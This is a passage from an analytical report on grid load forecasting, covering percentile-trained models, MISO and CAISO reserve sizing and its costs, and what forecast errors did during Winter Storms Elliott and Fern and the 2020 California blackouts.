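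Market prices alone can favor a deliberately low schedule. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* used California market prices to estimate the costs of scheduling too much and too little power, and found that, on yearly averages, the cheapest level could be below the 50th percentile of forecast demand. It concluded that prices leave out part of the cost of a shortage and added a "reliability premium". The premium makes the operator's caution explicit, but its size remains a policy choice.

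### Training a model to forecast a percentile

An ordinary model aims for the middle of the range of likely loads. To make it forecast the level that load stays below with probability *q*, an engineer changes the penalty for errors in training:

- if load exceeds the forecast, loss = q × (load − forecast)
- if load is below the forecast, loss = (1 − q) × (forecast − load)

For *q* = 0.9, a forecast 100 MW too low has a loss of 90 and one 100 MW too high has a loss of 10, the same nine-to-one ratio as in the dollar example. Suppose ten loads from 101,000 to 110,000 MW, in steps of 1,000, are equally likely. A forecast of 105,500 MW, the middle, has an average loss of 1,250. A forecast of 109,000 MW has an average loss of 450, the lowest possible, and any forecast between 109,000 and 110,000 MW has the same average loss.

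*Reliable Grid Forecasting*, a January 2026 study, judged models by what an operator would have to do about their errors. One measure is the share of hours in which load exceeded the forecast. Another is the reserve, as a percentage of the forecast, that would have covered the shortfall in 99.5% of hours. The study tested 24-hour-ahead forecasts of California's load, with each model trained in three ways: on squared error, on three percentiles at once (2.5, 50 and 97.5), and on those percentiles with an added penalty for forecasting too high.

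The table shows two of the four models. The last column, calculated here for an average load of 25,000 MW, adds the model's bias to the reserve it requires. This sum is roughly the capacity above actual load that the operator would have to schedule.

| Model and training | MAPE | Hours with load above forecast | Reserve required | Bias (MW) | Bias plus reserve, share of average load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
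| iTransformer, ordinary | 9.34% | 50.6% | 28.70% | +109 | 29% |
| iTransformer, percentiles | 10.08% | 21.2% | 13.83% | +1,862 | 22% |
| iTransformer, percentiles with penalty | 5.04% | 38.4% | 15.18% | +456 | 17% |
| PowerMamba, ordinary | 3.95% | 38.4% | 12.91% | +371 | 15% |
| PowerMamba, percentiles | 4.19% | 34.6% | 13.65% | +480 | 16% |
| PowerMamba, percentiles with penalty | 9.01% | 6.2% | 7.42% | +2,027 | 16% |

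Training on percentiles halved iTransformer's reserve requirement, partly by raising the whole forecast by about 1,750 MW. The researchers call this "fake safety", because the operator would pay for the capacity through an inflated schedule instead of reserves. Penalising high forecasts reduced iTransformer's bias but increased PowerMamba's, whose forecasts were then too high in 94% of hours. That version of PowerMamba has the lowest reserve requirement in the study, but its total need is slightly higher than the ordinary version's.

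The iTransformer gains are probably exaggerated too, because the ordinary version was an unusually weak baseline. Its MAPE was 9.34% here but 4.15% in the study's other test, which covered different dates and retrained the models regularly. No model in the table is close to the 2.3% average error CAISO reports for itself, so the reserves, at 7 to 29% of load, don't indicate how much California needs. The comparison does show why a buyer should ask for the forecast's bias alongside any figure for reduced risk.

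### Requirements that change from day to day

MISO raises its reserve requirements for hours that machine-learning models identify as risky. The models predict how uncertain the next day will be before the day-ahead market closes at 10:30 Eastern time. According to *Dynamic Reserve* (2026), a paper on the method, this uncertainty includes errors in load, wind and solar forecasts, as well as plant outages, changes in trade with neighbours and transmission limits.

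MISO first applied the method to the hour of peak load, in January 2024, and extended it to all hours in March 2026, which can change how a day is classed. On 16 March 2026, the peak hour had only medium uncertainty, but so many other hours were medium or high that MISO classed the whole day as high, according to *Operationalizing Uncertainty*, a presentation published by ESIG, an association of grid engineers.

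MISO sets the unexpected part of ramp capability using ten-minute forecast errors from the same season of the past two years, giving the more recent year a 70% weight. It uses the 95th percentile of those errors for each hour of a normal day and the 97th for a high-uncertainty day. If errors followed a normal distribution, the 97th percentile would be only 14% above the 95th, so the machine-learning model's output would decide between two fairly similar amounts, though fatter tails would widen the gap.

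MISO also calculates one percentile for errors in net load and another for steam and gas plants' deviations from their instructions, then adds the two. The sum covers a larger share of errors than the chosen percentile implies. If the two errors are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 400 and 300 MW, their 95th percentiles add up to 1,150 MW, which covers nearly 99% of the combined error. Covering 95% would take only about 820 MW. MISO planned to start switching ramp capability between the two levels in June 2026 and regulation in September.

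California sizes its reserves with percentile forecasts. ESIG's *An Imbalance Reserve Product to Manage Uncertainty* (2024) describes the original design, in which the operator would fit the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of the gap between day-ahead forecasts and real-time net load. CAISO's *Recreating Mosaic Requirement for Imbalance Reserves With Data Available in OASIS* (2025) describes a two-stage method. The first stage predicts a percentile of the error separately for load, wind and solar, using the size of each forecast, so an afternoon with 15,347 MW of forecast solar, as at 14:00 on 5 October 2025, gets a different allowance from a cloudy one. The second stage combines the three into a requirement for net load, because the three errors seldom reach their extremes together.

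CAISO began buying these imbalance reserves when its extended day-ahead market opened on 1 May 2026. Upward reserves cover net load above the forecast, and downward reserves cover net load below it.

### Who pays for the extra percentile?

Before the launch, CAISO had lowered the forecast error it planned to cover from the 97.5th percentile to the 90th, with a matching change for downward reserves. In *Comments on 3/24 DAME Configurable Parameters Working Group* (2026), CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring asked it to cover even less. The design assumed that running out of imbalance reserve would force CAISO to break its contingency reserve requirement, at a penalty of at least $247 per MWh. On that assumption, the last megawatt at the 90th percentile, which CAISO needs one time in ten, is worth up to about $25 per MWh.

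The monitor answered that CAISO usually has other ways to cover the gap, since real-time markets are meant to do that. When CAISO adjusts its own plant commitments for uncertainty after the day-ahead market, it has used the 75th percentile or lower on the vast majority of days.

The state's Public Advocates Office, which represents electricity customers, made rough estimates of the annual cost of the choices in the same set of comments. It read the prices and quantities off CAISO's charts for one simulated day, 12 March 2026, and multiplied by 365.

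| Percentiles covered (up and down) | Reserve needed if errors are normal | Cost for the day | Cost over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75th and 25th | 0.67 × spread | $46,000 | $17 million |
| 90th and 10th | 1.28 × spread | $182,000 | $66 million |
| 97.5th and 2.5th | 1.96 × spread | $440,000 | $160 million |

The cost rises roughly with the square of the amount of reserve, because each extra megawatt also raises the price of all the others. The Public Advocates Office compared these costs with Brattle's projection that the new market would save California $148 to $319 million a year. CAISO objected that some of these costs are not new, since customers already pay for similar protection through uplift, real-time purchases and contracts with plants. The objection is fair, but CAISO had not estimated how much those other payments would fall.

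The California Energy Storage Alliance's *Comments on 4/16 DAME Configurable Parameters Working Group Meeting* (2026) argued the opposite, that smaller requirements undermine the purpose of the product. The alliance represents battery owners, who can sell these reserves.

Upward reserves for California cost about $1.7 million in each of May and June, and downward reserves cost $1.25 million in May and $0.36 million in June, according to CAISO's *Monthly EDAM Performance Report* (2026). At that rate, the reserves would cost about $30 million a year, less than half of the advocates' estimate of $66 million. Costs could rise in late summer, when net load peaks and spare capacity is scarce. Hildebrandt's *Department of Market Monitoring report* (2026) found that real-time prices tracked day-ahead prices closely from May to July, so the smaller requirement had not led to repeated, unexpectedly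 high real-time prices.

### Why many control rooms still schedule to one number

These operators all still give their scheduling software a single load figure for each hour rather than a range. The software schedules energy to meet that figure and adds a fixed block of reserves. Even MISO's model predicts a single value for uncertainty, though the operator's researchers are exploring versions that would predict a range.

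Market rules are part of the reason forecasts remain coarse. PJM's day-ahead market clears on the specific quantities that buyers bid for, and PJM uses its own forecast only in the reliability run. New England changed its rules in March 2025 so that the day-ahead market must also cover the operator's own forecast. If the forecast is 15,000 MW and the market has scheduled 14,700 MW of physical supply, the market now pays plants to stand ready to produce the other 300 MW. Previously, the operator would have had to fill that gap after the market closed. The ISO-NE External Market Monitor finds that the new day-ahead reserve markets lower uplift. But the rule still uses a single number as the forecast, so if that number is 400 MW too high, the market buys 400 MW too much.

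Scheduling for a range of possible demand also takes much more computation. The software would have to choose one set of plants that works acceptably across, say, 20 possible load curves, with a separate output for every plant on each curve. That makes the problem about 20 times as large, and PJM has two and a half hours between the close of bidding and the deadline for results. Researchers have also tried training forecasts directly on the cost of the resulting schedules, but training then requires solving the scheduling problem repeatedly, and *Reliable Grid Forecasting* rejects this as often too slow for large models.

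The third reason is that a reserve product makes the cost of insurance visible. When an operator quietly starts extra plants or adds 300 MW to the load forecast, the cost is hidden in uplift payments and slightly different prices. A reserve product has its own price and its own line in the accounts, so someone has to justify the percentile of forecast error it covers. This visibility led to the argument in California.

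### What is a point of accuracy worth?

No operator discussed here publishes the dollar value of one percentage point of forecast accuracy, but the figures above allow two rough estimates.

The first calculation uses California's reserve costs from May and June 2026. Suppose CAISO's average load error fell from 2.3% to 1.3%, and that load accounts for half of the squared error in net load, with wind and solar making up the rest. The spread of the net load error would shrink by about 19%. If reserve cost is proportional to the square of the reserve, it would fall by about a third, saving about $10 million a year at actual prices or $22 million at the advocates' estimate. At June's wholesale price of $24 per MWh, California's energy would cost roughly $5 billion a year, so the saving would be 0.2 to 0.4% of that. This leaves out any savings from a cheaper choice of plants or smaller uplift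 payments.

The second estimate prices the errors themselves. With normal errors and the best percentile,

average cost per hour = (cost of a missing MW + cost of a spare MW) × h × spread

where *h* is the height of the standard bell curve at that percentile. One percentage point of PJM's average load is about 880 MW of spread.

| Cost of a missing MW | Cost of a spare MW | Best percentile | Value of one point for PJM, per year |
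|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $10 | 75th | about $100 million |
| $900 | $100 | 90th | about $1.35 billion |

The costs are invented, and they determine almost all of the result. A missing megawatt costs $900 only in the few hours when supply is tight, so the second row greatly overstates the value over a year. The first row is closer to an ordinary hour but leaves out the tight ones. Any such estimate also assumes that accuracy improves equally in all hours. A model that gains a point of accuracy on mild nights and nothing on days like 18 June would be worth much less.

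### How often does forecast error threaten supply?

PJM exceeded its balancing goal in every month of 2025 and in every month of 2026 through July, according to Smoker and Kimmel's August 2026 *System Operations Report*. The goal is to stay within NERC's frequency-dependent limit on imbalance in 99% of minutes. That allows about 446 minutes outside the limit in a 31-day month, but no more than 30 in a row. PJM therefore corrected its imbalances quickly, but its forecasts may still have been poor and the corrections expensive.

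According to ReliabilityFirst, which oversees reliability in much of PJM's territory, the preliminary record load on 2 July 2026 came within 1,000 MW of the level that had a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded in PJM's long-term forecast. The day-ahead forecast missed the peak by more than 3% on seven days that month, and PJM recorded reserve shortages on five.

| Date | Five-minute shortages | PJM's explanation |
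|---|---|---|
| 1 July | 13 | Many transmission limits; solar output fell faster than expected |
| 2 July | 4 | Plant failures |
| 5 July | 5 | Few plants available; about 2,400 MW of solar lost in 25 minutes |
| 8 July | 5 | Over 1,000 MW of solar lost earlier than forecast; trade changed by 1,000 MW at 19:00 |
| 15 July | 10 | Too little generation, with 500 MW of exports; trade changed by 900 MW at 20:00 |

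PJM does not mention the load forecast in these explanations, nor did it in June, when it blamed plant failures, trade, congestion and fading solar output. On 15 July the forecast of the peak was too high. But PJM's explanation for 8 July may be incomplete, because it mentioned only solar and trade when load at the peak was nearly 4% above forecast. Solar output that fades earlier than expected is also a forecast error, in net load (demand minus wind and solar output).

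In February, by contrast, PJM attributed all 34 of the month's shortages to load above forecast. February, April, June and July together had 82 shortage intervals, totaling just under seven hours. During a reserve shortage, customers still have power, but the operator has less spare capacity than its rules require. The closest PJM came to cutting customers off in July was two alerts at the second of NERC's three emergency levels, when operators ask customers with demand-reduction contracts to use less power. The month's list has no alerts at the third level, when an operator is cutting off customers or about to.

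Plant failures usually take up more capacity than errors in the load forecast. Over the 13 months to July, PJM had an average of 12,144 MW out of service through unplanned failures, more than the roughly 9,000 MW by which its forecast missed the peak on 18 June. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because dispatchers know about most of those failures when they schedule. But a plant that trips unexpectedly at 19:00 leaves a shortfall, just as higher-than-forecast load does.

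Reserves also deliver less than promised. On 21 July, PJM called on plants and customers that had promised 2,494 MW of quick response, and had received 1,829 MW when the event ended eight minutes later. Some of that shortfall is expected, because plants need up to ten minutes to reach full output. By July, PJM had counted only one event that lasted at least ten minutes, on 1 March, and the response was 71% of the assigned amount. At that rate, an operator that needs 3,000 MW would have to buy about 4,200 MW.

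## What happened when forecasts missed in extreme weather?

Nobody lost power in PJM's reserve shortages of 2026, but extreme weather has caused more damage in other cases. Operators deliberately cut off customers in California in August 2020 and across the US southeast in December 2022. In January 2026, PJM prepared for a record load that did not occur, and payments to plants ran to hundreds of millions of dollars. Forecast error contributed to these three events to very different degrees.

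### Winter Storm Elliott: the forecasts were too low

The National Weather Service flagged a high risk of severe cold on 14 December 2022, nine days before the worst of Winter Storm Elliott, and operators began issuing alerts on the 16th, but they underestimated the load. *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), a joint report by staff from FERC, NERC and the regional reliability bodies, examined the eight operators at the centre of the event, from PJM to the Carolinas. Each had forecast the peaks of 23 and 24 December four, three, two and one days ahead, and 56 of these 64 forecasts were too low.

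The inquiry's staff slides, FERC's *December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott Grid Operations* (2023), give the combined misses.

| Peak | Too low, forecast two days ahead | Too low, forecast one day ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 23 December | 23,047 MW (8.8%) | 17,773 MW (6.8%) |
| Saturday 24 December | 13,316 MW (5.1%) | 10,033 MW (3.9%) |

The worst day-ahead miss by a single operator was 11.6%, for the Friday. PJM's forecasts for both days were about 8% below the actual peak, according to PA Environment Daily's (2023) summary of PJM's review. Sotkiewicz's *Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance* shows that even after the cold arrived, at 5:45 on Friday morning, PJM's forecast for 8:00 on Saturday was still 8.62% too low. Yet PJM missed its 3% target on only one day between 1 and 23 December, so its average error for those weeks would have looked fine.

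Part of the error came from the weather forecasts, but backcasts that used the actual temperatures were still wrong. Most of the models were trained on three years of data that included few or no cold holiday weekends. Temperatures in one operator's area were three standard deviations below its normal December lows. Most operators expected the holiday to lower load, as holidays usually do, but in that cold it didn't.

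Electric heating probably made this worse. A heat pump draws modest power in mild cold, but in severe cold it switches to resistance heaters, which draw much more. According to FERC, the hourly demand of such a home at −10 °F can be up to four times its demand at 32 °F. Suppose a home uses 3 kW at 32 °F and 12 kW at −10 °F, and a model was trained only on temperatures down to 20 °F, where each degree of cold added 0.1 kW. Extending that trend to −10 °F gives 7.2 kW, which is 40% too low. The speed of the temperature drop also mattered. Temperatures in Charleston, West Virginia, fell 42 °F in six hours, and heaters that normally switch on and off had to run continuously.

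### Plant failures were the larger cause

Operators in the southeast cut off more than 5,400 MW of load, the largest deliberate cut in the history of the eastern interconnection. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility whose local distributors serve about 10 million people, cut about 3,000 MW at the worst point. Duke Energy's two utilities in the Carolinas cut over 1,900 MW, and the Kentucky utilities LG&E and KU cut over 300 MW. Two South Carolina utilities made cuts of less than 100 MW each that lasted minutes.

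At the worst moment, plants with 90,500 MW of capacity had newly failed, in addition to those already out of service. That is about five times the combined day-ahead forecast miss for Friday and nine times the miss for Saturday, when most of the cuts took place. The ratios are crude because the failures cover a wider area than the eight operators serve and were at their worst a few hours after Saturday's early peak. But no reasonable adjustment would make the forecast miss larger than the failures.

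For Friday, PJM forecast a load of 126,968 MW and called on more than 155,750 MW of plants, according to its *Winter Storm Elliott Overview* (2023). That left almost 29,000 MW to spare, enough to cover a load miss of 8%, or roughly 10,000 MW, nearly three times over if the plants had run. By 8:00 on Saturday, however, about 46,000 MW of PJM's plants had failed, and with planned outages about 57,000 MW were unavailable.

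A low forecast also affects which plants are ready, so counting megawatts understates the forecast's role. Many gas plants had not bought fuel in advance, and by the time the operator called on them there was none to buy. A higher forecast might have prompted an earlier call. But all fuel problems together, including frozen gas wells, caused only 24% of the lost capacity. Owners blamed mechanical and electrical faults for 41% and freezing for 31%.

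Earlier calls might have prevented some of those failures as well. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) found that 70.5% of its units that had not run in the four weeks before the storm broke down during it. Nobody has estimated how many would have kept running after a warm start. The load forecast was at most a contributing cause of the cuts, and a perfect forecast would probably have reduced them but not prevented them.

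### How the imports disappeared

Several operators were relying on power from their neighbours. One winter plan assumed 1,000 MW of purchases, and two others showed a shortfall in extreme cold without outside purchases. Low load forecasts made the problem worse because operators underestimated how much they needed to buy. TVA (2023) reports that its ten-day forecast influences how much power it buys in the day-ahead market, so a low forecast tends to lead it to buy too little.

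The inquiry's chronology shows the same few hundred megawatts passing between operators as each ran short.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 December, 6:12 | TVA has lost over 5,000 MW of plants. It declares the highest level of emergency and gets power from PJM, MISO, Duke and Southern Company. |
| 9:38 | PJM halves its 500 MW delivery to TVA because a line inside PJM has reached its emergency limit. |
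| 10:15 | LG&E and KU send TVA 243 MW. |
| 10:31 | TVA cuts off about 5% of its load, over 1,500 MW, for the first time in its history. |
| 16:29 | PJM, now losing plants itself, withdraws 400 MW from LG&E and KU. TVA replaces it with 400 MW of its own. |
| about 18:00 | TVA takes its 400 MW back. LG&E and KU start cutting off over 300 MW of load. |
| 24 December, from 4:30 | Duke's utilities lose imports, including power from PJM, and later cut off customers. |
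| 6:12 | TVA loses more imports and doubles its cut to 10% of load, about 3,200 MW by its own estimate. |

LG&E and KU cut off 54,637 customers, the first time they had done so in an energy emergency. The load they cut was less than the 400 MW of imports they had just lost, so they might have avoided the cut with that power. Their plants were also producing less than planned, and load reached a winter record that day. A year later, the Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023) still expected its own investigation to determine the root causes.

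PJM cut its power deliveries to TVA in the morning because of an overloaded line, but in most cases the seller's own plants had failed and it had no power left to send. More transmission lines between these particular utilities would therefore have helped little. Lines to places outside the worst of the cold did help. Southern Company received 1,000 MW from Florida Power & Light on the Saturday morning and cut off no customers. PJM asked for reserves from the northeast five times under an agreement worth up to 1,500 MW. As the calculation with correlated errors showed, neighbours can't help each other when they all run short at once, and here their forecasts had missed and their plants had failed at the same time.

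PJM came close to cutting off customers itself. At 4:25 on Saturday morning the interconnection's frequency averaged 59.936 hertz over one minute, just below the 59.95 at which operators have to respond. PJM then called on customers under contract to reduce their use. It first estimated that they had cut 7,400 MW over the two days but later found they had cut about 3,500 MW.

### Winter Storm Fern: the forecast was too high

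Three years later PJM made an error of about the same size in the other direction. On 22 January 2026 it forecast a peak of 147,347 MW for 8:00 on Tuesday 27 January, according to PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026). That would have beaten the winter record of about 143,900 MW, set in January 2025. The forecast temperature was about 2 °F lower than on the day of the record, which PJM expected to add about 2,000 MW, and load had grown by about another 2,000 MW.

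Tuesday's load peaked at about 136,400 MW. The highest momentary load of the cold spell, 140,049 MW, came two days later, so comparing it with the 147,000 MW forecast for Tuesday understates the miss. The forecast did not improve as Tuesday approached. At 18:00 on Monday, PJM still expected 147,242 MW, which was 8% too high.

Buyers in the day-ahead market came much closer to peak demand than the forecasts did. The table compares each day's highest forecast, the highest amount buyers bid for, and PJM's preliminary peak.

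| Day | PJM forecast, 18:00 the day before (MW) | Day-ahead bids (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Forecast error | Gap between bids and actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 26 January | 137,764 | 130,348 | 134,000 | +2.8% | −2.7% |
| Tuesday 27 | 147,242 | 137,183 | 136,400 | +7.9% | +0.6% |
| Wednesday 28 | 144,440 | 133,187 | 136,600 | +5.7% | −2.5% |
| Thursday 29 | 141,425 | 135,913 | 139,000 | +1.7% | −2.2% |
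| Friday 30 | 141,706 | 132,636 | 138,500 | +2.3% | −4.2% |

The bids were off by 2.5% on average and PJM's forecast by 4.1%. This doesn't prove that buyers are better forecasters. They also bid below PJM's forecast on the weekends before and after, and their bids averaged 5.9% below it over the event. Buyers who habitually bid low will look accurate whenever PJM's forecast is too high. On Friday, an operator that relied on the bids would have been almost 6,000 MW short before counting reserves. Still, a 10,000 MW gap between PJM's forecast and the bids is useful information, and it was available on Monday afternoon.

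### Warmer air and closed schools

PJM attributes the miss partly to weather forecasts that were too cold all week, even one day ahead. The "effective" temperature, which accounts for wind, was 6 °F warmer on Tuesday than forecast the previous Thursday, and 5 °F warmer on Friday than forecast on Tuesday. PJM also cites schools and government offices that stayed closed after the storm, which had left more than 10 inches of snow in parts of the region.

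The 6 °F temperature error accounts for roughly 6,000 MW of Tuesday's 10,800 MW miss, or a little over half, at PJM's own rate of about 1,000 MW per degree. At the 1,600 MW per degree implied by the December 2025 cold snap, it accounts for nearly 90%, though wind and snow inflated that rate. Closures and faults in the load model explain the rest, between about a tenth and a little under half.

The closures are harder to account for because schools announce them between 22:00 and 5:00, after PJM's 13:00 deadline for publishing its day-ahead forecast. The winter peak arrives between 7:00 and 9:00, and by 5:00 PJM has already committed its slow plants. Nobody collects the announcements in one place or one format, and PJM says they are hard to convert into megawatts. Remote work has also made closures more common, so past storms may be a poor guide.

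Those factors don't fully excuse Wednesday's miss, because by Tuesday evening PJM knew that the morning forecast had been nearly 11,000 MW too high. Subtracting half of that error from Wednesday's forecast would have cut the miss from 7,800 MW to 2,400 MW. Applying the same rule again on Thursday would have turned a forecast 2,400 MW too high into one 1,500 MW too low. That error is small for that week, but it is in the direction operators fear. A dispatcher who remembered Elliott would understandably not take 5,400 MW off the forecast for a freezing morning.

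### What did the $805 million pay for?

*Winter Storm Fern*, a presentation from PJM's market monitor (Romero Luna, 2026), reports $805 million in uplift from 24 January to 2 February. Uplift is paid to plants that run at the operator's request without recovering their costs. It came to about $27 per MWh of load, on top of an average real-time price of $290 per MWh. Neither the monitor nor PJM has broken down how much of the total was due to forecast error, gas contracts or precaution.

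Gas contracts explain much of this. Traders sell weekend gas as one package, so PJM had to tell gas plants by 9:00 on Friday 23 January whether it would need them from Saturday morning until 10:00 on Tuesday. Tuesday's 8:00 peak fell in the last hours of that package. Pipelines also required many plants to take gas at a steady rate, and some plants told PJM that they would have to run for 72 hours if they ran at all. A plant that PJM wanted for two cold mornings therefore burned expensive gas through the nights between, often at a loss. About 99% of the uplift went to plants that mainly burn gas. Only 61 units received about two thirds of it, which suggests that individual plants' fuel costs and running constraints mattered more than a general surplus of capacity.

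PJM's daily figures allow a crude estimate of how much forecast error added to uplift. On Monday, Thursday and Friday, when the forecast missed the peak by less than 3%, uplift averaged about $85 million a day. On Tuesday and Wednesday, when the miss was much larger, it averaged about $184 million. If gas contracts and precautions would have cost $85 million a day anyway, the forecast error added about $200 million over the two days, a quarter of the total.

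That number could be too high or too low. Gas in the northeast passed $100 per million British thermal units on the Tuesday, many times its usual price, so some of the extra cost would have arisen even with a perfect forecast. But some plants ran at a loss all weekend because PJM expected a record on Tuesday, and the estimate counts that cost under gas contracts. I think the number shows only that the forecast was probably not the main cause. A better forecast on Monday would also have come too late to save much of the money, because PJM had to decide on Friday.

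Precaution helped PJM during Fern. Fuel problems took out about 1,600 MW of its plants at the peak of Fern, compared with about 9,500 MW at the peak of Elliott. Romero Luna credits PJM's early scheduling since Elliott. PJM's slides give another reason: gas producers had prepared better, and output in the northeast fell by about 5%, against 30% during Elliott. Both explanations are plausible, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. PJM also had enough power to sell MISO up to 3,000 MW of emergency energy on 24 January and to send 400 MW to South Carolina for almost two days a week later.

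The monitor traces the problem to the market's rules. Owners can collect PJM's payments for being available in an emergency even if their plant takes 48 hours to start or can't start below 10 °F, and PJM then has to schedule around those limits. Some members would prefer to recover the cost of cautious scheduling through market prices instead of uplift payments. By the monitor's rough estimate, raising reserve and energy prices by $200 would have reduced uplift by $298 million but added $5.9 billion to energy costs, assuming that the two prices rise together one for one.

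### California 2020: a good forecast and a blackout

CAISO ordered rotating blackouts on the evenings of 14 and 15 August 2020, the first in California for almost 20 years. It cut off about 1,000 MW on the first evening and 500 MW on the second. The root-cause analysis that CAISO published with the state's utility regulator and energy commission in January 2021 contains little criticism of the load forecast. CAISO's day-ahead forecast was within roughly 1% of the actual peak on both days.

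Buyers were much further off, scheduling about 3,400 MW less in the day-ahead market than their customers used at each day's peak. The blackouts came later, around 18:30, as solar output faded. By the evening peak in net load, the gap was about 1,800 MW on Friday and 3,200 MW on Saturday, still larger than the cuts.

Low schedules did harm because they made supply look plentiful. Suppose plants and imports can supply 47,000 MW, load will be 46,500 MW, and buyers schedule only 43,000 MW. There appears to be 4,000 MW left over, and the market sells, say, 3,000 MW of it to buyers in other states. On the day, the operator has 44,000 MW for a load of 46,500 MW. Purely financial bids to supply power, which no plant backs, can hide the shortage further.

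After the market closes, CAISO runs a second process that uses its own forecast and should have caught this. Because of an earlier software change, that process approved exports that the physical supply could not support. The system had the correct number but did not use it to limit exports. CAISO changed the process within weeks.

The analysis also blames planning. The state's capacity targets had not kept up with the need for power after sunset, and imports were scarce because the heat covered the whole West. Forecast error was the smallest of the causes listed.

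### Why rare days go wrong, and why operators lean high

| | PJM, 23 December 2022 | PJM, 27 January 2026 | California, 14 August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead forecast of the peak | About 8% too low | About 8% too high | About 1% too low |
| Load cut off | None in PJM; over 5,400 MW in the southeast over two days | None | About 1,000 MW |
| Main cause of the harm | Plant failures | Gas purchase rules and precaution | Planning, low schedules and exports |

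The blackout happened to the operator whose forecast was the most accurate of the three. PJM missed by 8% twice but kept its own customers supplied both times, once narrowly. A forecast error leads to a blackout only when spare capacity is also lost for some other reason. Severe weather tends to cause both at the same time, because it can freeze power plants or leave neighbouring grids short of power.

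Severe weather also makes forecast errors larger. Models have the fewest past examples to learn from when several rare conditions coincide. Elliott combined extreme cold, a sudden drop in temperature and a holiday weekend. Fern combined extreme cold, deep snow, closed schools and a new habit of working from home. A model may have been trained on each of these conditions alone and still have no data on their combined effect. Elliott has since added one more example to the training data, but it did not include closures like those in PJM's territory in 2026.

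People can sometimes correct for what is missing from the data. Two of the eight operators in the Elliott inquiry, LG&E/KU and the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper, routinely added a margin to the model's load forecast to allow for error. They had the smallest average errors for 24 December. Two operators are limited evidence, though, and a fixed addition helps whenever the model's forecast is too low, whatever the reason. The same addition in PJM during Fern would have made the forecast for every peak in the table less accurate.

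The record up to 2022 gave operators a reason to err on the high side. In four of the five severe cold events since 2011, some operators' load forecasts were too low at the coldest time, and a megawatt of shortage costs far more than a megawatt of surplus. After Elliott, PJM openly added a safety margin by starting plants early. There is no evidence that it also inflated its load forecast for Fern. Temperature forecasts were too cold all week, which explains most of the error. It is better to keep the safety margin out of the load forecast, because an operator that pads the forecast and then adds reserves pays for the margin twice.

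### The rules since Elliott

The inquiry made non-binding recommendations. Its staff urged operators to improve their forecasts for extreme cold by sharing methods that had worked. They also suggested looking several days ahead, allowing for uncertainty in the load forecast, and starting plants before the cold arrives, with payment for the fuel even if a plant never runs.

The binding rule on forecasting is a NERC standard on operations planning, TOP-002-5, which took effect on 1 October 2025. It came out of the Texas blackouts of February 2021 more than out of Elliott, although FERC approved it afterwards, in February 2024. Each balancing operator must have a written process for extreme cold, with three methods in it:

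- a way to identify an extreme cold period in its own area;
- a way to set an adequate reserve margin, taking account of how plants performed in earlier cold spells, including their fuel supply and trouble starting;
- a way to produce an hourly forecast for five days, covering expected plant schedules, demand patterns, reserve needs and the weather.

To comply, PJM added a field to its bidding system where gas plant owners report concerns about their fuel supply, and its staff found the reports useful during Fern. A separate NERC standard, EOP-012, covers protecting plants against freezing, the larger cause of the Elliott cuts.

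TOP-002-5 does not limit forecast error or require a forecast range. Fern hit in the first winter under the standard. PJM had an hourly forecast five days ahead, as required, and its figure for Tuesday's peak differed from the day-ahead forecast by about 100 MW, but both were about 11,000 MW too high. A range might have shown dispatchers that demand could fall short of the forecast record, but they would still have had to decide on Friday morning how much gas to request for the weekend.

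## What new risks would come with relying more on learned forecasts?

Operators have used neural networks to forecast load since the 1990s, and no inquiry appears to have traced a blackout to such a forecast. Kroposki (2025), in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a presentation from a US national laboratory, says more broadly that engineers have used AI in energy systems for decades. Winter Storm Elliott comes closest to a counterexample, but plant failures mattered far more than the low forecasts. In California in 2020, ordinary market software following rules written by people approved too many exports.

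That record is reassuring about small networks that run alongside other models while a forecaster checks the result every day. It is weaker evidence about an operator that replaces all its models with one large one, buys its model from the same company as its neighbours, or stops reviewing the forecast.

### Days unlike the training data

A load model's output has the same form every day, so operators cannot tell from a forecast of 141,000 MW alone whether the training data included a hundred similar days or none.

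*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partners, lists model drift over time as a risk for essential services. Drift is easier to detect than a single large error. Suppose a model's daily error averages 1.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. A seven-day average then has a standard deviation of about 0.23 points (0.6 ÷ √7), and an operator might investigate whenever it passes 2.2%, three standard deviations above normal. If a new factory or a faulty meter permanently raises the daily error to 2.5%, the seven-day average passes 2.2% on the fifth day. If a storm causes a 6% error after six ordinary days, the average reaches only 2.14%, too low to prompt an investigation.

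Even a perfect monitor of past errors would not have warned of Elliott, because PJM's errors had been small for most of that month. An operator needs to check tomorrow's conditions before it commits plants. The simplest check flags any input outside the range of the training data, and it would probably have flagged Elliott's cold. It misses days when each condition is within that range but the combination is rare. If 3% of days are holidays, 3% are severely cold and the two are independent, a severely cold holiday occurs about once in three years, so three years of training data would contain one on average.

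Operators already have two tools that could catch such combinations. If New England's similar-day search finds no match at first, the other models may be short of precedents too. Operators can also compare different kinds of models. If tomorrow will be 8 °F hotter than any similar day in the data, boosted trees add almost nothing for the extra heat, while a regression with PJM's hot-weather slope of 2,600 MW per °F adds 20,800 MW. Operators should investigate a gap that large. Agreement is less informative, since models trained on the same three years can all be wrong at once.

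When a check raises an alarm, the operator can switch to a fallback model, usually a simpler one. The fallback costs some accuracy on ordinary days, so the alarm has to be right often enough to pay for itself. Take a main model that misses by 1.5% on normal days and 8% on abnormal ones, and a fallback that misses by 2.5% and 4%. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is genuine, switching lowers the average error when

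1.5 + 6.5p > 2.5 + 1.5p

which means *p* above 0.2. An operator could therefore tolerate four false alarms for each real one, and more if it fears shortages more than surpluses.

The best measurement of how much a fallback helps comes from the French lockdown, when a blend of models had roughly half the error of the unchanged model in the first month, though with the benefit of hindsight. No operator appears to have published how often its monitoring detected a failing model in time.

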